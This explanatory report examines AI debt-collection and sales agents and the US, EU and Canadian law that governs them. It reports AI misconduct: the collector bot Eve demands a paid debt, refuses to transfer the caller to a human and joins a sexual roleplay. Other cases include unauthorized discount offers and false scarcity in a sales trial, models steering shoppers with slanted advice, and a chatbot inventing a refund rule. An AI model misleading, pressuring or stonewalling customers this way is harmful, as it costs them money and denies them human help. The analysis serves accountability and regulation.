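In May 2026, WIRED reported on AI agents that call people about debts. According to Futurism's summary of the report, one agent called a Seattle man named Ben about a $266 dispute with a former landlord. The agent, which was named Eve and had an obviously artificial voice, called on behalf of a company named ProCollect and asked whether he wanted to pay by card or bank transfer.

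Ben had already settled the dispute, but Eve refused to connect him to a person. He began testing its limits and eventually drew it into a quasi-sexual roleplay in which he was "just a little guy" and his debt was a giantess. After a few minutes the call went to a human, who confirmed that he had settled.

Three things went wrong here, probably for different reasons. The demand for money looks like a records problem. The employee could see that the debt was settled, but perhaps the data Eve had didn't show it. A polite and honest bot would have made the same demand from the same data.

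The bot may have refused to transfer the call because its prompt discouraged transfers, because it had no connection to the staff, or because it misunderstood the request. It could also have learned to refuse in training, if the developer rewarded it for finishing calls without human help.

Only the roleplay fell outside Eve's job, and it is poor evidence of spillover because Ben started it and many general-purpose models will join in a game that a user proposes. If anything, the collector's role failed to suppress the underlying model's tendency to play along. Futurism based its account on what Ben told WIRED, and didn't report which model Eve used or whether anyone had fine-tuned it.

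### Incidents with clearer causes

The Chinese lender's AI caller pressured borrowers by following a script, which Choi and colleagues describe. The caller usually asked for payment within two hours. It warned of more calls, late fees and damaged credit, and sometimes raised the possibility of informing the borrower's emergency contacts. People at the lender had chosen these tactics, which explains the pressure without assuming that the software had developed its own tendency to pressure people.

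The software would have seemed callous to borrowers who yelled or complained about the calls. It had no category for those responses, so it moved on to its closing lines, much as it did when it couldn't understand someone's accent.

The FTC, the main US consumer protection agency, has published a transcript of a call from a self-described "artificial intelligent notification bot". The message falsely tells people that a lawsuit requires the tax authorities to settle everyone's old tax debts.

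The call sounds like a recording, and nothing in it requires a language model. The false claim most likely came from whoever wrote the script. Treating every call that mentions AI as a case of model misbehavior would therefore exaggerate the problem.

Tannenbaum reports that monitors in the Javo trial found unauthorized discount offers, and agents on two sites were paused for a total of five site-days. Tannenbaum doesn't say whether Javo or GPT-5.2 made the offers, but a separate audit of 2,000 conversations per model found three unauthorized offers by GPT-5.2 and none by Javo.

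The model might have invented the discounts, or it might have offered ones that had just expired, since both models worked from store data that updated once a day. A filter that checked offers against the same data would have missed the expired discounts. Sales training is a less likely explanation if the offers came from GPT-5.2, which had sales instructions but no sales training.

None of these incidents shows a sales-tuned model pressing or misleading someone in a conversation that had nothing to do with sales.

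### What complaints leave out

People complain about what they notice. They are likely to notice a demand for a debt they have already paid, and to tell others about a bot that joined in a sexual game. They are much less likely to notice slanted advice. When Salvi and colleagues told models to persuade, 78 percent of participants reported no bias, so most would have seen no reason to complain.

False claims can also go unnoticed. In the political experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, the share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate barely correlated (0.05) with whether people felt their partner had lied. Similarly, De Freitas and colleagues found that the promise of "one more thing" kept people longest, yet only 4 percent of those who kept writing reacted negatively to it, compared with 33 percent for a line in which the bot grabs the user's arm.

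A low complaint rate is weak evidence that a sales bot is honest. Tannenbaum reports 0.18 complaints per 1,000 visitors with Javo and 0.20 with no agent. This suggests that Javo didn't annoy many people, but not that it gave them balanced advice.

Reading conversations is better than waiting for complaints, though the results depend on what the auditors count. In the Javo trial, auditors found false urgency, false scarcity or invented popularity in 0.01 percent of Javo's messages and 0.05 percent of GPT-5.2's. Given the number and typical length of the audited conversations, that is probably about one message from Javo and three from GPT-5.2.

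The auditors' instructions also included a label for pressure after refusal, such as a third offer to someone who had said they were just browsing. The published results give no rate for it, even though such persistence is the habit a firm should most want to check for after sales training.

### What a useful log contains

To find out why Eve behaved as it did on Ben's call, an investigator would need the account data Eve received, its system prompt, the exact model version, and a list of the actions it could take, such as transferring a call, as well as a full recording. They could then replay the call and change one thing at a time.

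| Possible cause | What would point to it |
|---|---|
| Bad records | The data sent to the bot listed the debt as unpaid, and the demand disappears when someone corrects it |
| Prompt or settings | The instructions discouraged transfers or the bot couldn't make them, and the refusals stop when this changes |
| Training | The version from before fine-tuning refuses much less often with the same prompt and data |
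| Ordinary error | The recording shows misheard speech, or both versions fail occasionally with no clear pattern |

One replay isn't enough, because a language model can answer the same message differently each time. Suppose the fine-tuned model refuses a transfer in 60 of 200 replays and the original model refuses in 58. Fine-tuning then explains very little. If refusals fall to 5 after the investigator deletes a sentence in the prompt about keeping callers on the line, the prompt is the main cause. An outsider with only a complaint can't run these tests, and neither can a deployer if its supplier has replaced the old model and no copy was kept.

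The log should keep the original audio as well as the bot's summary. The Chinese lender's AI recorded whether each borrower had promised to pay. A research assistant read 100 transcripts that the AI had marked as promises and found no promise in 16 of them. A later caller who relied on such a label could accuse a borrower of breaking a promise they never made, and the mistake would look like bad record-keeping even though the bot had created the record.

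To find spillover, a firm would have to search its logs for conversations unrelated to sales or collections, such as when a shopper asks about a medical symptom or a debtor wants help with a letter. It could then give the same messages to the model as it was before sales training. The Javo trial came fairly close to a suitable design because it assigned visitors at random. But it didn't include the untuned model, and both bots had instructions in their prompt to hand requests outside their scope to a person.

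Some developers make the causes of a bot's misconduct easier to trace by limiting what it can say. *Following the Flow the Law Requires* (Pornpichitsuwan, Pachtrachai and Kraisingkorn, 2026) describes a Thai debt-collection agent that speaks only sentences from an approved catalog. A single specification generates its instructions, controls its tools and defines its tests. If the agent threatened a debtor, an investigator could look up the sentence and ask who had approved it. If it demanded money that the debtor had already paid, the remaining possible causes would be the account data and the model's choice of sentence.

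## United States rules on automated selling and debt collection

Most of the US rules on automated selling and debt collection are older than language models and apply to a company's conduct whether a person or a machine communicates with the consumer. Someone who gets a false threat from a collections bot may never learn whether bad records, a prompt or training caused it, but under US law the cause often matters less than what the company did.

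Suppose a collection agency's AI calls Dana, who lives in Sacramento, on her cellphone to collect $900 she owes on a credit card. The agency is working for the bank that issued the card.

### Permission to call

The Telephone Consumer Protection Act of 1991 (TCPA) bans calls to cellphones that use an "artificial or prerecorded voice" unless the person called has given express consent beforehand, with exceptions such as emergencies. In *Implications of Artificial Intelligence Technologies on Protecting Consumers from Unwanted Robocalls* (2024), the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates telephone calls, confirmed that AI-generated voices count as artificial because no person is speaking. It also refused to exempt systems said to be as good as a live agent, so calls from a fluent bot require the same consent as recorded calls.

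Dana has probably already consented to the calls. The FCC has long considered borrowers who put a phone number on a credit application to have consented to calls from the lender about that debt. She may have given her number years before the bank considered using AI.

Mistakes about consent can be expensive because the TCPA lets people sue for $500 per call, or up to $1,500 if the violation was willful. Duane Morris' *The Fifth Circuit Green Lights Oral Consent Under The TCPA* (2026) describes a pest-control company's customer who wanted $36,000 for himself and millions for other people who received its prerecorded calls.

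He lost because the Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi, decided that oral consent is enough. This matters for sales bots because the FCC requires written consent for sales calls with artificial or prerecorded voices, while the statute requires only "prior express consent". According to JD Supra, a legal news site, the court relied on recent Supreme Court decisions, including *McLaughlin* (June 2025), that free judges from following the FCC's interpretations.

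The FCC's ruling on AI voices is also an interpretation, and the law firm Troutman Pepper Locke lists it among the subjects that *McLaughlin* affects. The ruling would probably survive a challenge. TCPAWorld's *AI CALLS AFTER MCLAUGHLIN* (2025) points out that the word "artificial" is in the statute, so a judge could ignore the FCC and still conclude that a synthetic voice needs consent. The requirement for written consent had no such support in the statute.

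Two later proposals would not relax the rule on AI voices for sellers or debt collectors. Swenson (2026), in *FCC considers allowing more political robocalls before midterms*, reports a request to let political groups call cellphones with artificial voices without consent. The FCC's *Implications of Artificial Intelligence Technologies on Protecting Consumers From Unwanted Robocalls* (2024), a separate document from September of that year, proposed a definition of AI-generated calls and a new duty to disclose them, but the proposal isn't binding.

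### Seven calls in seven days

The Fair Debt Collection Practices Act (FDCPA) of 1977 bans harassment by debt collectors. Regulation F, issued by the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), specifies what counts as harassment. Its *§ 1006.14 Harassing, oppressive, or abusive conduct* sets a limit of seven calls in seven days.

Under the limit, the agency shouldn't call Dana about the card debt more than seven times within seven consecutive days, and after a conversation with her about it, the agency should wait a week before calling again. If the bot reaches her on a Tuesday, the next call should come no earlier than the following Tuesday. She can shorten the wait by agreeing to an earlier call, for example by telling the bot to call back on Friday.

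The limit covers telephone calls and ringless voicemail, which leaves a message without ringing the phone. It doesn't cover texts, emails, or calls that fail to connect, such as those that get a busy signal.

It also applies separately to each debt:

most unanswered calls in a week = 7 × number of debts

If Dana had a medical debt and two card debts with the same agency, it could call 21 times in a week without exceeding the limit. (Student loans under one account number count as a single debt.)

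The seven-call limit is a presumption, not a strict cap. If the agency stays within it, the law presumes that its calls weren't too frequent, but Dana can try to prove otherwise. Her case would be stronger if the agency made two unanswered calls within five minutes, made all seven calls in one day, or called after she had said that she didn't owe the money. An automated dialer could easily do any of these unless it was programmed not to.

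The ban on repeated calls requires an "intent to annoy, abuse, or harass". When someone challenges the presumption of compliance, the CFPB assumes in its commentary that collectors intend the natural consequences of their actions, so a person called by an AI model wouldn't have to show that the model itself intended to annoy them.

An agency that goes over the limit can also defend itself, for example if it called back after a dropped call to finish negotiating a settlement. In the commentary's example of an excuse that doesn't work, a collector makes an extra call to offer a "one-time only" discount that supposedly expires the next day, even though it could offer the same discount until the end of the month. A model trained on successful sales calls could easily learn this trick.

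Texts and emails still fall under Regulation F's general ban on conduct whose natural consequence is to harass, oppress or abuse someone. The CFPB says that many unsolicited texts a day for several days would probably break it, and so could seven permitted calls combined with a stream of emails. But the regulation sets no numerical limit on texts or emails that a firm could program into its bot. This matters because a language model can write a new, personal message every time at almost no cost. When the National Consumer Law Center (2022) asked consumer advocates about the first months of Regulation F, they reported more collection by email and text, though most collectors seemed to be following the call limits.

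If Dana tells the bot to "stop calling", the agency must stop phoning her about the debt, with narrow exceptions. But her request only helps if the software recognizes it, and the Chinese lender's AI caller had no category for people who complained about its calls.

### What the bot can say

The FDCPA also bans false, deceptive or misleading statements and unfair means of collecting, such as adding a fee that neither the contract nor the law allows. It covers debts that people owe for personal or household purposes, in any medium, including chat. Here is how it would apply to some things a bot might do on Dana's call:

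| What the bot does | Likely result under the FDCPA |
|---|---|
| Demands $1,400 when she owes $900 | Illegal, a false amount |
| Claims that she will be arrested if she doesn't pay today | Illegal, a false threat |
| Says that the bank never gives discounts, when it sometimes does | Probably illegal, a misleading statement |
| Refuses a discount and asks for a quarter of the debt this week | Usually legal |
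| Never mentions the bank's hardship plan | Usually legal, unless this makes another statement misleading |

The law therefore allows most of the firmness that distinguished DebtGPT from the plain model. It is much stricter about the lies in KnownLieBench's debt cases, where false statements about the customer were common.

A collector must also identify itself meaningfully when it calls, and it has five days from its first communication to tell the debtor how to dispute the debt. If Dana disputes the debt in writing within 30 days of receiving that notice, the agency must stop collecting until it sends her verification. It mostly can't discuss the debt with her parents or colleagues, whom the Chinese lender's callers would have treated as emergency contacts. The law also bans collectors from using obscene language, and its text has no exception for cases where the debtor uses it first, as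 Ben did with Eve.

Neither the Fair Debt Collection Practices Act (FDCPA) nor the Telephone Consumer Protection Act (TCPA) expressly requires a bot to say that it is an AI. Both focus on identifying the business that is calling. But if a consumer asks whether she is talking to a person and the bot says yes, that answer would be hard to reconcile with the ban on deception.

A debtor can recover any actual losses plus up to $1,000, and usually doesn't have to prove that the collector meant to break the law. The collector has a defense if the violation was unintentional and resulted from a genuine error, despite procedures reasonably adapted to avoid it. An agency that never tested its bot has a weak defense if the bot makes something up on a collection call. Agencies therefore have a reason to test their bots on collection calls, but little reason to test them on anything else.

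### If the bank calls Dana itself

The FDCPA and Regulation F mostly apply to companies that collect debts for others or whose main business is collecting debts. A bank that collects its own card debts in its own name is a creditor, not a debt collector, so the limit of seven calls doesn't apply to it. The bank loses this exemption if it uses another name to pretend to be an outside agency.

The Supreme Court ruled in *Henson v. Santander* (2017) that a company collecting unpaid debts it has bought isn't collecting them for someone else. Such a company may still legally be a debt collector if debt collection is its main business.

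This is a large gap, because a lender is exactly the kind of firm that might train one model for sales, collections and its hardship line. Several other rules still apply to it:

- The TCPA's consent requirement covers "any person" who makes these calls, as the FCC's *Rules and Regulations Implementing the Telephone Consumer Protection Act of 1991* (2026), a draft of an order it adopted that autumn, puts it.
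- The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 bans unfair, deceptive or abusive practices by companies that offer consumer financial products, including banks.
- Some states extend their debt collection laws to creditors. California's Rosenthal Act applies many of the FDCPA's standards to companies that regularly collect their own consumer debts, so Dana would have more protection than a debtor in a state without such a law.

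The federal rules differ most when a debtor wants the calls to stop. Until recently, someone could withdraw consent under the TCPA in any reasonable way. Wiley's *FCC Revises TCPA Rules for Informational Calls, Seeks Comment on Further Changes* (2026) describes an FCC order that, since November 25, 2026, has let a caller name one exclusive method if it discloses that method clearly. The method can be an automated voice or keypad option, a standard word such as "stop" in reply to a text, or a website or phone number.

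If a bank's bot tells a debtor to opt out through a website, and she tells the bot to leave her alone instead, the TCPA no longer requires the bank to treat this as a withdrawal of consent. An outside collection agency would still have to stop phoning her, because Regulation F has its own rule. It seems odd that a debtor's plain request has less legal force when the bot is calling for her own bank than when it is calling for a collection agency.

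The order also lets callers limit an opt-out to one category of informational calls. In an example from the FCC's draft, a customer who opted out of a bank's payment reminders could also have lost its fraud alerts under the old approach. Opting out of a marketing call still ends all marketing calls from that caller that require consent.

### Selling her something

No equivalent of the FDCPA covers sales bots. The main federal rule is the Federal Trade Commission Act, which bans unfair or deceptive practices in commerce. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces it against most businesses, though not banks.

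A practice is deceptive if a claim or omission is likely to mislead a consumer acting reasonably about something that could affect their choice. The seller doesn't have to intend to mislead anyone. When a bot invents a refund rule, or tells a customer that only two phones are left when there are hundreds, it doesn't matter whether the model detected that the claim was false.

The law is less clear on slanted advice, like the steering toward sponsored books in Salvi and colleagues' experiment, because such advice needs few false claims. The strongest legal objection is probably that shoppers weren't told the books were sponsored. A shop could fix that with a label, but labels had no clear effect on what people chose, so disclosure may do more to protect the seller from complaints than to protect buyers from being steered.

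The test for unfairness is stricter:

unfair = substantial injury + not reasonably avoidable + not outweighed by benefits to consumers or competition

All three conditions must be met. A bot that makes a third truthful offer after two refusals may irritate Dana, but she can close the window, so the second condition usually isn't met. The case would be stronger against a subscription bot that never lets her cancel.

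The Telephone Consumer Protection Act covers a sales bot that phones a consumer but not one that the consumer visits on a website. The law on texts is changing. In July 2026 the Seventh Circuit, the federal appeals court for Illinois, Indiana and Wisconsin, decided that texts don't count as calls in private lawsuits over the do-not-call rules. The law firm Holland & Knight (2026) notes that the decision doesn't affect claims about artificial voices and autodialers.

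California also has a law on bots that promote sales. *Business and Professions Code section 17941*, reproduced by Public.Law, makes it illegal to use a bot online to mislead someone about its artificial identity in order to knowingly deceive them about the content of its messages and encourage a sale. The company has to intend both to hide that the bot is artificial and to deceive the person about the content, which is hard to prove if a model simply makes something up. A company that clearly discloses the bot isn't liable under this law even if the bot lies, although it may still be liable under the general ban on deception. The law wouldn't cover the agency's call to Dana, which is neither online nor a sale.

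### Getting through to a person

California will require more of businesses with over $500 million in annual revenue from January 2027, under AB 1609, its new law on customer service chatbots. According to the text in GovBuddy's *AB 1609* (2026), these businesses won't be allowed to present a chatbot as human, and they will have to disclose that it isn't if a reasonable person would probably be misled.

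They also have to offer a simple way to ask for a human during business hours. The business must make a good-faith effort to connect a customer who asks within 15 minutes or schedule a contact within one business day. It must also try to keep later waits to 15 minutes at a time and an hour in total. Using reasonable commercial standards designed to meet these targets counts as good faith, so one long wait won't necessarily break the law.

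Only public prosecutors can enforce AB 1609, with penalties of up to $5,000 for a first violation and $10,000 for each later one. These penalties are small for a company of this size, unless prosecutors count each customer as a separate violation. Hospitals are exempt for most of their communications, as are credit reporting agencies.

A California State Assembly analysis of an earlier version of the bill mentioned disputed debts among the problems that make "chatbot purgatory" especially harmful. But the final law may not help Dana deal with a collection agency, because it covers customer service relating to the sale or delivery of goods and services, and she is a customer of the bank rather than the agency. Many agencies are also too small for the law to cover. If the bank called and she wanted to dispute a charge, she would have a much better argument that she has a right to speak to a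 person.

Federal law gives consumers no general right to speak to a human. California's law on companion chatbots wouldn't help them, because it excludes bots used only for customer service, as the law firm O'Melveny explains.

### Who enforces the rules

In June 2023 the CFPB published *Chatbots in Consumer Finance*, a report on problems much like Eve's. The agency estimated that 37 percent of Americans used a bank's chatbot in 2022, and described customers caught in loops with no way to reach a person. It warned that financial companies could break the law if their chatbots gave wrong information or failed to recognize that a customer was disputing something.

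The report created no duties, so there was no rule to repeal. It is also weak evidence of what the CFPB would do now, because the bureau has new leadership and withdrew 67 guidance documents in May 2025, saying it wanted to reduce the burden on companies. The report's warning is still a reasonable reading of the law, because it rests on statutes such as the FDCPA and Dodd-Frank. But neither lenders nor debtors can assume that the bureau would act on it now.

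State attorneys general can act without the CFPB because nearly every state has its own ban on unfair or deceptive practices. In January 2026, Kentucky's attorney general sued the companion-app company Character.AI, partly under the state's consumer protection act, over alleged harm to children. The same month, California's attorney general ordered xAI to stop its Grok model from producing sexual images of people without their consent, citing the state's unfair competition law among others. Neither case is about selling or debt, but both show that states can pursue an AI product without a special AI law. A state could use the same kind of statute against a bot that lies about debts.

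The federal government has tried to limit state laws written specifically for AI. A 2025 budget bill included a moratorium on such laws, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 in July to remove it. That December, President Trump signed an executive order directing the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. The order also directed the FCC to consider a national disclosure standard that would override state ones.

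An executive order can't repeal a state law by itself. That takes an act of Congress, a valid federal rule or a court decision. California approved AB 1609 nine months after the order, and companies should therefore prepare to comply with it in January. Older consumer protection laws are less exposed to the order because it targets laws about AI. For debt collection, the FDCPA explicitly allows states to protect consumers more than it does.

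### A model that carries its habits elsewhere

None of these rules requires a company to test a model outside its assigned role. They regulate different parts of what a bot does with a customer:

| Rule | What it mainly governs |
|---|---|
| FDCPA's bans on deception and unfair means | What the collector says, and what it tries to collect |
| Regulation F's call limit | How often the collector calls |
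| Regulation F's general ban on harassment | The likely effect on the debtor, in any medium |
| TCPA | Consent, and disclosure of who is calling |
| FTC Act | What the seller says or leaves out; for unfairness, the harm that results |
| California's law on sales bots | Disclosure |
| AB 1609 | Disclosure and access to a person |

Spillover can still be illegal. Suppose a bank fine-tunes a model to collect debts and then uses it in a budgeting app. A customer asks the app which bill to pay first, and it tells her to pay her credit card bill because her landlord can't evict her for paying late. If the claim about eviction is false, the bank has probably deceived her, whether or not the collections training caused the app's answer.

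If the model instead gives only true answers but keeps steering her toward the card payment, it may break no rule. The call limit doesn't apply to a conversation she started with her own bank. The bot has disclosed that it is an AI, and its answers would pass a check for false claims. She might argue that the bank took unreasonable advantage of her trust, which Dodd-Frank can treat as abusive, but she would first have to notice the pattern. The bank probably wouldn't notice it either, unless it compared the app's answers with those the model gave before collections training.

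## European and other rules, and who is liable

A bank's bot that gives only true answers but keeps steering a customer toward her card payment may break no US rule. It could more easily break European law, because the EU's Unfair Commercial Practices Directive of 2005 covers pressure on consumers as well as false claims. The directive applies before, during and after a sale. In 2017, in a Lithuanian case called *Gelvora*, the EU's Court of Justice applied it to a company collecting loans it had bought. Europe therefore has no equivalent of the large gap in US law for lenders and some debt buyers.

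### When persistence becomes illegal

A practice is misleading if it contains false information, or presents true information deceptively, and is likely to lead an average consumer to a decision, such as buying something or paying a bill, that they wouldn't otherwise have made. Leaving out important information can also be misleading. The business need not have intended to mislead anyone. In a 2015 case, a Hungarian cable company had told a subscriber the wrong end date for his contract, and the Court held that one wrong answer to one customer could be a misleading practice. Even one refund rule invented by a chatbot could therefore break the law.

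A practice is aggressive if it uses harassment, coercion or undue influence, significantly impairs the average consumer's freedom of choice, and is likely to change their decision. Courts look at its timing and persistence, any abusive language, threats of action the business can't legally take, and obstacles to cancelling. They also ask whether the business knowingly exploited a serious misfortune.

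The directive also has a blacklist of practices that are always unfair, whether or not they changed anyone's decision. One is making "persistent and unwanted solicitations" by telephone, email or other remote media.

Suppose a phone company's sales bot offers Tomás, a customer in Lisbon, a more expensive plan, and he says no. If the bot makes two more offers in the same chat, that's probably legal, because the blacklist doesn't specify a number of refusals and he can close the window. If the bot texts him every day for the next week, the blacklist's ban probably applies. If he asks to cancel his contract and the bot makes him turn down five offers before showing him how, the general test for aggressive practices provides a better argument than the ban, because the offers have become an obstacle to leaving.

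The blacklist restrains sellers more than debt collectors. It exempts repeated contact that national law allows for enforcing a contract, so a collections bot can call again about an unpaid loan. But the bot must still meet the general test. A false threat of bailiffs would count against the lender, and so might extra pressure on a debtor who had just told the bot about a death in the family. The pressure would count only if the lender knew about the death, which would be hard to deny if the bot's log recorded it.

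Slanted but truthful advice is harder to challenge. In *Compass Banca* (2024), the Court accepted that cognitive biases can impair an average consumer's decisions. That may help a customer whom a bot has steered without lying. The Court also held that when a lender offers a loan and an unrelated insurance policy together, this is not automatically an aggressive practice.

### What the Digital Fairness Act would change

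The European Commission's *Digital Fairness Act* (2026), proposed on November 11, would replace the directive with a regulation but keep the tests for misleading and aggressive practices. A regulation applies directly in all 27 EU countries, whereas each country has to turn a directive into national law.

For sales bots, the most important addition is probably Article 10, which would ban online interfaces that are likely to deceive or manipulate consumers. EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026) explains that a similar ban already exists for online platforms, while the new one would cover every trader with an online interface. A chatbot's messages presumably count as part of its interface, since they make up most of it, but it would help if the final text made this explicit. Because the ban would cover interfaces that are "likely" to deceive, a firm whose model had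 learned in training to falsely claim that products were running out couldn't defend itself by showing that nobody had designed it to.

The European Commission's proposed Digital Fairness Act blacklists 62 practices, ten of them manipulative designs, according to Dolejš's Czech summary, *Evropská komise předložila návrh Digital Fairness Act*. These designs include creating an impression of scarcity and presenting a refusal as the wrong choice, and a bot can easily do either in conversation. The Commission could later add more designs without a new law.

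Some companion apps use guilt or curiosity to keep users from leaving. According to Sibony, Esposito and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection*, the proposal makes clear that the law protects the decision to keep using a service. Using these tactics when a user says goodbye could then be unfair even if the user never paid for anything.

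The proposal's newest rules, in Article 26, cover software that can enter into contracts for a consumer, such as a shopping agent. Legal 500's *Digital Fairness Act Targets AI Agents* (2026), by the Irish law firm William Fry, explains that the consumer would choose at the start whether to confirm every purchase, some or none. But if the agent's provider earns a commission on a purchase or has another conflict of interest, the agent would always have to disclose this and ask for confirmation.

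Asking for confirmation is stricter than a "Sponsored" label, which did little to change what people chose in Salvi and colleagues' book experiment. But it might not be much more effective, because someone the agent has already persuaded will probably confirm. The article also seems not to cover financial services or bots that recommend products but can't buy them.

### Personalization, vulnerable customers and human contact

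Article 12 would ban advertising based on profiling if the trader is reasonably certain that the consumer is a minor, or if the profiling uses sensitive data such as health or religion. Article 13 would ban harmful personalized prices for minors and vulnerable consumers, but only if the trader is reasonably certain that the consumer is in one of these groups.

Article 12 would probably apply if a customer mentioned her diabetes and a bot used this to advertise life insurance to her. It probably wouldn't apply if she mentioned losing her job and the bot advertised a payday loan, because unemployment isn't on the list of sensitive data. According to the blog, the Commission's impact assessment had favored a broader ban on advertising that exploits vulnerability, but the proposal left it out.

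She would have to rely on the general rules, which the proposal would improve slightly. The current directive mostly ties vulnerability to infirmity, age or credulity, and the new wording would add any misfortune or circumstance serious enough to impair a person's judgment. Sudden unemployment could qualify. The proposal doesn't settle what happens when a model detects that a customer is vulnerable but the firm doesn't. This could happen with the model that learned to single out susceptible users in Williams and colleagues' experiment.

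Xinhua's *EU proposes stronger online consumer protections, direct fining powers* (2026) reports that the proposal would also ensure access to human customer service. Inside Privacy's *Digital Fairness Act Series*, written before the proposal, explains that businesses in the EU can't make a chatbot their only contact channel, but that consumers had no general right to demand a person in the middle of a chat, a gap the proposal would fill.

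Wilson's *EU gives consumers right to talk to human instead of AI chatbot* reported in July 2026 that shoppers would soon have a narrower right, to ask for a person, under EU rules that Ireland's Department of Finance was putting into effect. The Connaught Telegraph's *New law gives consumers right to speak to human instead of chatbot* (2026) described the right as covering shopping over the phone.

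The finance department's role suggests that the source is a 2023 EU directive on financial services sold at a distance, which member states had to apply from June 19, 2026. It lets a consumer dealing with a chatbot or similar tool ask for a person before signing up, and afterwards in justified cases. If this is the right law, it covers someone taking out a loan or buying insurance online, but not someone buying shoes. A debtor who already has the loan would have to argue that her case is justified, and she would have a good argument if the bot kept wrongly telling her that she had missed a payment.

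### Who would enforce it, and what is still open

National authorities enforce the current directive. Under the proposal and a companion regulation, the Commission could also investigate large cross-border cases and fine a company up to 6 percent of its worldwide annual turnover. Countries could still set stricter rules for financial services, as they can now, so a lender with customers in several countries would still have to check each country's law.

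None of this is law yet. The European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states' governments, have to agree on a text, and the rules would apply 12 months after the regulation enters into force. Busch, Eßmeyer and colleagues (2026), in *Digitalregeln*, a German collection of expert reactions, cite a timetable under which everything would be binding by 2030 at the latest. Busch, a law professor at the University of Osnabrück, welcomes the rules on shopping agents but points out a loophole in those on subscriptions. A paid contract would need the customer's express consent after a free trial but not after one costing one euro, so a subscription bot could avoid the requirement by selling a one-euro trial.

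Business groups mostly want less regulation. EUbusiness' *Digital Fairness Act* (2026) carries a joint response from three retail associations, which ask lawmakers to focus on enforcement and real gaps in the law and to avoid new burdens on compliant firms. Peters (2026), in *Upcoming Digital Fairness Act Risks Duplicating Existing EU Rules, New Explainer Warns*, made a similar argument for the technology industry group CCIA before the proposal came out. Existing law covers much of what a bot might do wrong, as the cable company case shows. But it would be hard to find a current rule that requires a shopping agent to stop and ask before making a purchase that earns its provider a commission.

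Consumer and digital rights groups want stronger rules. The European consumer organization BEUC had argued in *Towards the Digital Fairness Act* that EU law didn't deal adequately with unfair practices online. In *The EU Promises Digital Fairness*, written for European Digital Rights, a network of campaign groups, Domínguez de Olazábal (2026) welcomes the new bans but thinks the proposal leaves too much to users. For example, they would have to turn off addictive features themselves. Ströbele Romero (2026) reports in *Wie die EU Verbraucher im Internet schützen will* that Kim van Sparrentak, who will negotiate the law for the Greens in Parliament, expects this rule to produce another version of the cookie banner.

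Members of Parliament also disagree with the Commission about who needs protection. Christel Schaldemose, a Social Democrat, said that most people can be deceived online, which casts doubt on the line between average and vulnerable consumers. Salvi and colleagues' experiment supports her claim, since it did not select people for being vulnerable, and most of those the models steered noticed no bias.

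### The AI Act's ban on manipulation

The EU's AI Act regulates AI systems directly, but very little of it concerns ordinary sales bots. The law firm Goodwin (2025) describes the Act's duties for customer service chatbots as minimal unless the chatbots engage in explicitly manipulative practices.

Since February 2, 2025, the Act has banned AI systems that manipulate people harmfully. A violation needs all of the following:

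1. The system uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques.
2. Their aim or effect is to distort someone's behavior by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision.
3. The person makes a decision they wouldn't otherwise have made.
4. The decision causes significant harm, or is reasonably likely to.

A regulator doesn't have to prove that the firm wanted to distort anyone's choices, because the second condition can be met by effect alone. The word "purposefully" in the first condition is harder to apply to a habit that a model picked up in training. But the Commission accepts in its 2025 guidelines that a system can learn manipulative techniques from its data or by gaming human feedback, so a firm probably can't escape the ban just because nobody specified the tactic.

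For most selling, whether the ban applies will depend on the fourth condition, significant harm. The models in Salvi and colleagues' experiment changed many people's choices, but a worse e-book isn't significant harm, while a payday loan that someone can't repay could be. A second ban fits the loan better. It covers systems that exploit a person's age, disability or social or economic situation, and it also requires distorted behavior and significant harm. The guidelines' examples include advertising predatory financial products to people in desperate financial situations. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o came close to this in Maier and colleagues' payday loan experiment, though the users were simulated. Fines can reach €35 million or 7 percent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

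Since August 2, 2026, the Act has also required providers of AI systems that talk to people to design them so that people know they are talking to an AI, unless this is obvious. Eve, the collections agent with the obviously artificial voice, might have qualified for this exception. The Commission's November 2025 proposal to delay parts of the Act mainly concerned high-risk systems and did not change this duty or the bans. The Act classifies credit scoring as high-risk, but not selling or debt collection in general.

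### When tuning makes a firm a provider

The AI Act puts most duties on providers, so a firm that fine-tunes a model needs to know whether it has become a provider of a model or a system.

European Commission guidelines from July 2025 set a rough threshold for general-purpose models such as Qwen3-8B. A firm that modifies someone else's model becomes the provider of the modified version if the modification takes more than a third of the computing power used to train the original.

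Commercial fine-tuning rarely comes near this. For a model of a given size, the computing power is roughly proportional to the number of tokens (word fragments) it trains on. Alibaba trained the Qwen3 models on about 36 trillion tokens, so a third is 12 trillion. Javo learned from 4.6 million conversations. If each had 2,000 tokens (an assumption), the total would be:

4.6 million × 2,000 = 9.2 billion tokens

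That is less than a thousandth of the threshold. Reinforcement learning needs more computing power per conversation, because the model writes many replies for each one it learns from, but a firm would still need to use over a thousand times as much to reach the threshold. Computing power is also a poor guide to how much a model's behavior changes. For example, Betley and colleagues made GPT-4o broadly misaligned by training it on 6,000 examples.

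For AI systems, meaning finished products such as chatbots, the amount of tuning doesn't affect who counts as the provider. The provider is whoever develops the system, or has it developed, and puts it on the market or into service under their own name. A lender that commissions a collections bot and runs it under its own brand is probably the provider, even if another firm did all the training. If the lender instead buys a bot sold under a vendor's brand, the vendor is the provider and the lender is the deployer. The bans on manipulation apply to both providers and deployers.

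### The chatbot that promised a refund

The best-known ruling on a chatbot's mistake comes from Canada. In November 2022, after his grandmother died, Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about bereavement fares. It told him he could buy a ticket and apply for the discount within 90 days. The chatbot linked to a page with the real policy, which didn't allow refunds after travel. Air Canada refused to pay and later offered him a C$200 coupon.

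In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia ordered the airline to pay Moffatt, a customer misled by its chatbot, about C$812, including interest and fees. Air Canada had argued, in effect, that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. The tribunal rejected this because the chatbot was part of the airline's website. It found that the airline hadn't taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate, and that Moffatt had reasonably relied on it because he had no reason to think one part of the website was more reliable than another.

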